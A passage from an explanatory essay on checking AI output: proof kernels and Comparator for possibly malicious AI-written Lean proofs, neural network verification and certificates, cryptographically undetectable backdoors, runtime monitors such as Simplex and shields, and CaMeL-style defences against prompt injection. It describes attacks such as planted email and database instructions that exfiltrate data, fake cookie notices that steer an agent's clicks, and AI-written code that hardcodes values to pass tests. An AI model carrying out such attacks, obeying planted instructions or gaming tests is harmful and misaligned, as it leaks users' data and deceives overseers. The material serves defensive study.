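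Lean's larger kernel has advantages too. It can evaluate recursive functions directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of a calculation separately, which would make proofs with a lot of calculation much longer. Many Lean and Rocq users also want to run the programs they prove things about. And Lean stores every proof as an object, which allows Nanoda to recheck it. Paulson's point seems strongest for proofs from untrusted AI systems, where speed matters less and each extra feature is another place where a hostile search could find a flaw. Defensive checks have a similar drawback, because each one adds code to the kernel that someone has to audit.

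### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose someone writes the Collatz conjecture in Lean as "every natural number eventually reaches 1". Lean's natural numbers include 0. Zero is even and half of it is 0, so the procedure stays at 0 forever. The formal statement is therefore false, and a disproof takes a few lines. Every kernel would be right to accept that disproof, but it has no bearing on the actual conjecture, which is only about positive integers.

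Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement", according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, and the same limit applies to every kernel. To check that, a person has to read the theorem and every definition it uses. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about fluid flow needs formal definitions of a smooth force and of a solution to the equations, and a small change in either could make the theorem much weaker.

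The reader's job is harder when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Lean lets users redefine notation, so a file could display a familiar formula but give it another meaning. The file could also run code that interferes with Lean's check. The Lean manual therefore advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator.

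Comparator starts from a challenge file, in which someone trustworthy has written the theorem and its definitions and left the proof blank. The AI system submits a second file with the proof filled in. Comparator processes this file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep its code away from the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. It accepts the submission only if

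- the theorem and all the definitions it uses match the challenge exactly
- every kernel that the user has chosen accepts the proof
- the proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones

According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator originally used Lean's official kernel, and users could also install and enable another kernel, Nanoda. A single setting now makes it run several independent kernels, and the manual says to use it whenever a proof might be malicious. Users still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator's code and Lean's logic, and to assume that no flaw affects all the chosen kernels.

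With Comparator, a person can read a short challenge file instead of millions of lines of proof. If that file has "every natural number" where it should have "every positive number", Comparator will require the proof to match the mistaken statement exactly.

Specifications of programs go wrong in less obvious ways. If a specification is weak, an AI system can write a useless program and still prove that it meets the specification. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed," which is true of a proof of a given theorem. He contrasts proofs with tests, which an AI system can pass by writing the expected answers into the program. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents wrote in two weeks. It can compile Linux, but de Moura says it contains fixed values that are there to satisfy its tests.

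The lean-zip theorem, for example, says that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, which would also be true of a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged. Claude's version does compress data, but we know this from zlib's test suite and from reading the code, not from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover files compressed by other programs, which are most of the files a decompressor handles. To cover them, Claude would have to prove that lean-zip follows a formal version of the DEFLATE standard, and someone would have to confirm that the formal version matches the written one.

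Someone who specifies in Lean that two neural network routines must return equal floating-point results has to choose between two different theorems. Lean has allowed proofs about floating-point numbers since version 4.33.0, and it has two symbols for equality. The symbol == follows the usual rules for comparing floating-point numbers, while = compares the stored bits. The two floating-point zeros, 0.0 and −0.0, are therefore equal under == but not under =. NaN, the result of dividing 0.0 by 0.0, is equal to itself under = but not under ==.

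De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one, such as insertion sort for TimSort. This works well when a simple program for the task exists, and people can read it more easily than a page of logic. Attempting a proof can also reveal hidden assumptions. Veil, a tool built on Lean for checking how groups of computers coordinate, exposed an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of a method called Rabia.

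Benchmarks for AI-written proofs also have to deal with the gap between what a proof checker verifies and what was asked for. *July October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* describes APE-Bench I, which gives language models tasks from Mathlib's history, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, with instructions in ordinary English. Lean's compiler checks the code and the proofs but can't check whether they follow the instructions, so a second language model judges that. The judge is a learned component with no guarantee of soundness. If it passes a change that proves a weaker theorem than the instructions called for, Lean's kernel can't catch the error.

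## Checking the trained network itself

A checker that examines a network's answers has to run on each one. A proof about the network itself needs checking only once, and it covers a range of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. The proof about insertion sort covers every list, but it follows the routine's written steps. Unless someone compiled the network from a program, a proof about it must start from the weights alone.

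### Robustness within a region

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. Suppose a network gives an image x a score s(x, k) for each category k, and chooses category c because it has the highest score. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if for every image x′

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ s(x′, c) > s(x′, k) for every other category k.

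If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. Few people would notice the difference. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task more generally as showing that no input in a given set leads to an output in a given set of unsafe outputs.

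Local robustness is easy to specify because it doesn't require defining what a cat looks like, but for the same reason it guarantees little. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The proof also doesn't cover a photo of the same cat from another angle.

### Bounds for a network with two units

The simplest method of proof computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero:

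first unit = max(0, x)
second unit = max(0, −x)
output = first unit + second unit

Suppose an output of 1.5 or more is unsafe, and we want to show that the output stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Both units lie between 0 and 1. Adding these limits shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out 1.5.

In fact the output never exceeds 1. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1, so they can't both reach 1 at once. Interval bounds lose this connection because they treat the two units as independent. The bounds are sound, since the real output always lies between them, but they are too loose to prove the property. If x could vary only between −0.7 and 0.7, the upper limit would be 1.4 and the proof would succeed.

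Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, a straight line lies on or above each unit's output:

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, so the sum is 1 for every x and the output can't exceed 1. Linear bound propagation carries lines of this kind through all the layers of a network. Some verifiers use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several directions. Two units that depend on the same input share a direction, which preserves the connection between them.

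The lines happen to give the exact maximum here. In larger networks they usually leave some slack at each unit, and that slack can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

### Splitting into cases

A complete verifier always reaches a correct answer if it has enough time and computes exactly. It splits the problem into cases by which units are active, meaning their sums are positive. In the example, if x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the network outputs x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the network outputs −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so linear programming gives an exact answer. This is a standard technique for finding the largest value that linear constraints allow.

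With n units there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases, so even a small network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them by combining the two approaches. They compute bounds first, and split a unit into two cases only if the bounds are too loose. Each split tightens the remaining bounds, and units that are active throughout the region never need splitting.

No known method avoids the exponential growth for every network, because a network can encode a hard logical puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and consider the condition "a or b or not c". The unit

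max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each condition, the sum of the units is the number of conditions that fail. Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the encoding, so two more units for each variable calculate max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether both totals can be zero is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

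A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is. But anyone can check a proposed solution quickly by running the network on it. These two facts make the problem NP-complete, which puts it among thousands of problems that either all have fast methods or all lack them. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. This describes the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

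### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

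| Type of network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
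| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large, but only five inputs vary. Some of the VGG16 problems allow a change to just one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use attention, which weighs parts of the input against each other and is harder to bound than a ReLU unit. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, left out the photos that a basic method could settle, so the success rate over all photos would be higher than 123 in 200.

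The checks on control systems come closest to covering the whole network, because the properties must hold in every state the system can be in, not just near chosen examples. Six of the 12 networks passed and six failed.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's networks classifies small photos into ten categories and gets 83.5 percent right. For 66 percent of the photos, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 gets only 57 percent right, and α,β-CROWN certified its answers for 35 percent of the photos.

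Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. A model with 200 billion weights is about 1,400 times as large as VGG16, and 2.6 million times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in a pixel's brightness. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. If a model has 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model might have to try them all. To avoid this, it needs a set of texts with structure it can exploit, such as all those that match a given pattern.

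The sentence problems in VNN-COMP avoid this difficulty by leaving the language model out of the proof. The model turns each sentence and many rewordings of it into points described by 30 numbers. The researchers draw a box around these points, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording could fall outside the box, so the proof would not cover it. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN found a point that the classifier gets wrong, but that point may not correspond to any sentence.

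### Certificates from untrusted verifiers

Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so the reported verdicts alone can't show whether its proofs are valid. A competitor could have exposed a false proof by finding a counterexample, but the α,β-CROWN team had left out most photos with counterexamples when it chose the problems.

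Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. The result can depend on rounding when an output is very close to the limit, so the organisers use one fixed runtime version. To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier can supply a certificate, much as a certifying algorithm does for a greatest common divisor. The certificate lists the cases and gives a short proof for each.

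In the two-unit network, a certificate has to show that an output y of at least 1.5 is impossible. In the case where x is at least 0, three equations hold:

y − first unit − second unit = 0
first unit − x = 0
second unit = 0

Adding them gives y − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1, so y − x is at least 0.5, a contradiction. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the number of times the checker must add each equation. The other case works the same way, with −x in place of x. The checker also confirms that the two cases cover every input. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another, so the checker never has to search.

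The verifier Marabou has produced certificates of this kind since 2022. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes certificates for the ACAS Xu networks that together cover more than 1.46 million cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of those cases, and a separate trusted solver confirmed the rest.

Storing so many steps takes a lot of memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues shortened the certificates by working backwards from each contradiction and deleting the intermediate results it didn't need. They also removed results that had made a contradiction stronger than necessary. The table gives their averages.

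| Networks | Steps in the proof, before and after | Checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s |
| Digit classifier, seven layers of 250 units | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| Sentence classifier | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

Finding the proofs took longer than checking the shortened ones. The verifier took about 295 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. Without shortening, 57 of the 180 problems ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The simplest form of shortening eliminated these failures, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit. At VNN-COMP, where tools don't have to supply certificates, α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu problem within about two minutes, on faster hardware. A certified answer therefore still takes much more computation, and the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards.

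Trusting the certificate requires trusting the program that checks it. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make it accept a faulty proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents another checker, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and the paper proves its central method correct, including the use of the Farkas lemma. But according to *PICID* (2025), it doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust that step as well.

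*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes another checker, which accepts certificates from several verifiers. It has 800 lines of code, compared with around 20,000 for a leading verifier, and has checked proofs about networks with millions of weights. The certificates list only the cases, not the multipliers, so the checker has to solve each case again using Gurobi, a commercial linear programming package. Gurobi therefore belongs in the trusted base, and the 800 lines understate what users have to trust, as the 357-byte seed did for Guix.

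All these certificates are about the network's mathematical definition, so they don't cover the runtime's rounding or changes that a neural-network compiler makes. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require a proof of every property a tool claims to have established.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A certificate that goes through hundreds of thousands of cases uses no pattern in how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested whether such patterns can help. They studied single-layer transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list, and tried to prove that a network is right on at least a stated share of all possible lists.

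Running the network on every list gives the exact share it answers correctly. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64. If someone has worked out that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can use 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairwise comparisons to show that the larger number always receives more attention by some margin. It must also show that copying works for each of the 64 numbers. If the margin is large enough to outweigh everything else in the network, the answer must be right.

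The difficulty is that the weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. A short proof can't examine how they interact, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once. It might then guarantee only 60 percent accuracy for a network that is right on 99 percent of lists, while a longer proof that examines more of the weights would get closer to 99. Gross and colleagues found that a more accurate explanation improves this trade-off because it leaves less unexplained. They identified the accumulation of unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and suggested that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

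With this method, a bad explanation produces a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the checking program calculates its bound from the actual weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations, and lists two groups that later developed it further, Wu and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Researchers often discover what a part of a model attends to by studying a single input. This method proves limits on that attention for all inputs in a small region around the one studied. It takes about a second per example for the first layer, and it also works for the second. The proofs cover intermediate steps in the calculation, so they don't guarantee anything about the text GPT-2 writes.

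### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberate backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method, so even a better verifier might never expose them.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a network. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker hides a valid signature in tiny changes to the input, for example in the last digits of the pixel values, and the network then gives the answer the attacker wants. On other inputs the network behaves as it did before, so someone who can only run it would have to forge a signature to find a difference. This works for any network, though someone who reads the weights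 might notice the added check.

The second construction applies to certain networks in which the early weights are random and only the later ones are trained. The attacker uses the agreed data and training program, but chooses the "random" weights to contain a hidden pattern. Even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data can't detect this pattern. One version of the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The problem is to find a hidden direction in which noisy, random-looking data follow a repeating pattern.

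In these theorems, "undetectable" means that no algorithm with a realistic running time can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The two networks do differ, and an exhaustive search could find the difference, but it would take too long to be feasible.

The theorem limits robustness proofs. Suppose the trigger needs only a small change to each input. A sound verifier can then never certify the backdoored network as robust to changes of that size. If a fast, sound verifier regularly certified honestly trained networks of the same kind, its verdicts could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts the theorem. Any such verifier must therefore fail to certify most honestly trained networks too, so it would be of little use to honest developers.

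The theorems don't rule out other defences. A buyer could choose the random numbers and repeat the training, which would defeat the second construction. The attacker might still tamper with the data, though. A checker that examines each answer, such as the one for sorted lists, doesn't have to detect the backdoor.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows this for tasks where the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Suppose that shipping costs £3 per kilogram, and an attacker has made a network output £0 for a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. The user splits the weight at random, say into 3.7 and 6.3 kilograms, and asks for the price of each part instead. The network outputs £11.10 and £18.90, which add up to the correct £30. The attacker can't predict the split, so the trigger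 is very unlikely to reach the network. The user can repeat this with other splits and take the most common total, in case the network is wrong about a few weights.

The defence works without access to the network's weights, but it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable rule, at least approximately. In the shipping example, anyone who knew that price was proportional to weight could calculate any price from one quote. The method also covers polynomials and some more complicated functions, where this shortcut is less obvious. Nobody knows a rule of this kind for the questions people ask a language model, so a user can't split a question into random parts and combine the answers.

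## Checking what a learned system does while it runs

A checker can catch every wrongly sorted list, but if the network never sorts correctly, the user gets only rejections. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, avoids this by keeping a second sorting program in reserve. The main program is fast but unverified, and the reserve is bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

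### A simple controller in reserve

It is harder to check commands to a machine. Often nobody can say whether a steering command is the correct one, and no one can undo it afterwards. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, possibly a neural network, that nobody has to trust
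- a simple controller, which engineers have proved can keep the machine safe from any state in a certain set, called the recoverable region
- a switching rule, which reads the machine's state at short intervals and hands control to the simple controller before the machine can leave that region

A poor command still goes through if the machine would remain recoverable.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range of states that the backup can handle. Engineers also have to show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time.

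Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller does nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Switching at 40 metres would be too late, though, because the rule checks only every half second. In the meantime the learned controller might accelerate, say at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The rule should therefore allow another half second only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. In general, the condition is

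d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b),

where d is the distance, v the speed, T the reaction time (here the interval between checks), a the greatest possible acceleration and b the braking rate.

At 50 metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop if it brakes immediately. If braking began only at the next check, the car could hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h. With checks every tenth of a second, the learned controller could safely keep control until the car was about 43 metres away.

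A single formula can rarely describe the recoverable region of a more complicated machine. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find such a region by constructing a mathematical function that proves the machine can't cross from safe states to unsafe ones under the simple controller.

### Computing the safe actions in advance

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. It may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, a small program that blocks unsafe actions and lets the controller choose among the rest.

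Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the controller, which chooses valve settings, and the environment, which chooses the flows within those limits. The controller loses if the system ever breaks a rule. A program finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. It starts with the set of all states that obey the rules and removes any state from which the environment can force the system out of the set, whatever the controller does. Each removal may make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.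 The shield then allows an action only if every possible response from the environment keeps the system in the remaining set.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield doesn't let the controller open the valve above 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. Starting at 94 litres, with 2 litres coming in each second and none going out, the tank would reach 100 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

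A shield can list the safe actions before the controller chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing choices also works for a network that has finished training. Penalising unsafe choices during training doesn't guarantee that the controller stops making them, so the shield has to stay in place when the system is in use. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it must, given what its designers know about the environment. But the proof would not apply if a fault let in 3 litres a second, and opening the valve at 93 litres could then make the tank overflow.

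### An interpreter for plans that a language model wrote

The tank's controller has two actions, while a language model that manages someone's email can send any text to anyone. Such a model is an agent, meaning it can use tools as well as write answers. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. For example, an attacker might send an email containing an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox.

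CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), defends against this with an ordinary interpreter. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. A language model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

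```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_second_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, body="We meet tomorrow")
```

The model that writes this plan sees the user's request but not the email. The interpreter runs the plan one line at a time. A second language model reads the email and returns an address, but has no access to tools. Instructions hidden in the email can at most make the second model return a wrong address.

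Private information could still reach an attacker through a wrong address, so the interpreter also records where every value came from. Here, "address" came from "message", which came from outside. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, such as allowing only trusted recipients. If the address violates the policy, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

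Of the systems discussed here, CaMeL is the most similar to Richards's INTCODE interpreter. In both, a small program carries out simple instructions that come from a much larger component. Unlike the INTCODE interpreter, which runs whatever it receives, CaMeL's interpreter checks instructions as well as executing them. But it can't check whether the model's plan does what the user meant. For example, if the model wrote a plan that emailed a reminder to the wrong trusted colleague, the interpreter would send it.

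Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine the plan. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches runs, but can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces its policies every time the plan uses a tool.

This protection makes the agent less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as booking hotels and paying bills. Later tests used different models and settings and found lower rates. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 of 97 tasks completed with Claude Haiku 4.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

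The policies account for much of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Adding policies cut the number of completed runs, out of 48, from 32 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with the other. Bad plans also cause failures. In 22 of Nikolaou and colleagues' 97 tasks, the plan broke no policy but failed to do what the user wanted. The model has to write the whole plan before seeing any data, so it can't add a step if a result shows that one is needed.

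### Leaks and lost labels

CaMeL's interpreter is short compared with a language model, but it isn't always right about where information came from. Garby and colleagues describe a classic leak, which a program like this one can produce:

```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, body="rich")
```

The balance is secret. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the plan changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. With a balance of 50,000, the third line changes "small" and CaMeL marks it. The fourth line then does nothing, so "rich" stays true and unmarked, and the email goes out. With a low balance, "rich" becomes false and no email goes out, so the stranger learns something about the balance from whether the email arrives. An attacker can't dictate CaMeL's plans, so this isn't an easy attack, but it shows that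 the labels can be wrong.

Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter in Lean and proved that it has no such leaks. Changing secret or untrusted inputs can't affect what an observer of the program sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof also covers code that a language model writes during the run. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison somewhat favors the new agent, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can mark chosen pieces of outside data as trusted. The trusted base also includes Lean's compiler and runtime.

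Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, with the planted instruction, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email. Each copy of CaMeL had protected its own agent's plan, but the applicants' data still leaked.

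Their solution passes instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five language models, running 949 attacks on each.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so stronger attacks might have succeeded more often. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating instructions from data reduced it by another 3.2 points. Completion fell less for the two most capable models, by 13.4 and 0.85 points. This kind of protection may therefore reduce completion less as models get better at planning.

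### Certificates around a language model

Ordinary code can check more than provenance. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) treats the language model as a source of proposals and uses Lean to verify the calculations that follow. Suppose a medical system breaks a recommendation into separate claims and looks for evidence on each. It might report 95 percent support overall even though the drug's label contradicts one claim. Koomullil's certificate counts evidence for and against each claim, and proves that the system withholds any answer with too much contradiction.

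In a test on questions about encyclopedia articles, this check caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers. But a learned component still decides whether a passage contradicts a claim, and Lean doesn't prove that those judgements are right. It proves only that the system added them up correctly.

Another certificate covers an agent's actions. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small program carries it out only if Lean confirms that it meets stated conditions. In a test with files in an isolated environment, this check blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate destructive actions, such as deletions. The check fell short of Koomullil's 95 percent target because the conditions left out some kinds of unsafe action.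 Proofs can't make up for missing conditions, but the log of missed attacks makes it easier to find the conditions that need extending.

### Monitor code that matches its specification

The monitor is itself a program that someone has to write and compile. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes what to watch for, and a compiler turns the description into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a translation validator for Copilot. For each monitor, it tries to prove that the C code raises the same alarms as the description, at the same times and with the same values.

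One of their examples is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It signals for heat when the average is below 18 degrees and turns the heating off when it is above 21. The C code keeps the five readings in a table and overwrites the oldest each time. If all five are 19.5 and the next is 38.2, the average rises to 23.2 and the heating goes off. If 5.9 follows, the average falls to 20.5 and nothing happens.

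CopilotVerifier first shows that the table and the description start with the same values. It then assumes that they match at an arbitrary moment and proves that they still match after one more reading, so they match after every reading. For the thermostat, this takes 44 small proofs. Ten compare temperatures, 30 show that the code never reads or writes outside the table, and four compare the heating signals.

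The team finished the project in just under a year and found several bugs in Copilot's compiler. One affected a function that returns the sign of a number. The function should return 0 for 0, but the C code returned 1. The proofs apply to LLVM's intermediate code, so the back end that produces the final machine code still belongs in the trusted base. The proofs also can't show that 18 degrees is a sensible threshold.

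### Where the assumptions fail

Even a correct monitor protects people only if it receives accurate information about the system's state, checks every action before it is carried out, and can switch to a safe fallback. Someone must also be able to describe the harm in terms the monitor can evaluate.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can easily misjudge what state it is in. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover everything the screen might show. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of unprotected ones. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The model that reads the screen then reports a cookie notice, and the plan's branch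 for closing such notices clicks on the advertisement. The attack adds no instruction to the plan, so control-flow integrity still holds. A policy for clicks wouldn't help much, because the same click can close a notice on one screen and delete a file on another.

Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. They also devised attacks that exploit each defence's weaknesses. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a more promising defence, which restricts each branch to a list of websites and tools set before the agent starts. The agent may still misread the screen, but clicking on a false cookie notice can't take it to a site outside the list.

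When a plan fails in CaMeL, ordinary Python code outside its interpreter starts another attempt. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues moved the retries inside their verified interpreter. Error messages from failed attempts can contain untrusted data, which would make the next plan untrusted too, so their agent tries plans on simulated tools first and uses the real tools only after a plan has worked on the simulated ones.

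A fallback can fail when physical conditions change. On a wet road, the car in the braking example might slow by only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. The switching rule would still trigger the fallback when the obstacle was about 54 metres away, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, proposes a version of Simplex for physical failures that happen alongside software failures. Engineers can also assume the worst braking from the start, but the rule would then have to trigger the fallback at about 84 metres, even on a dry road.

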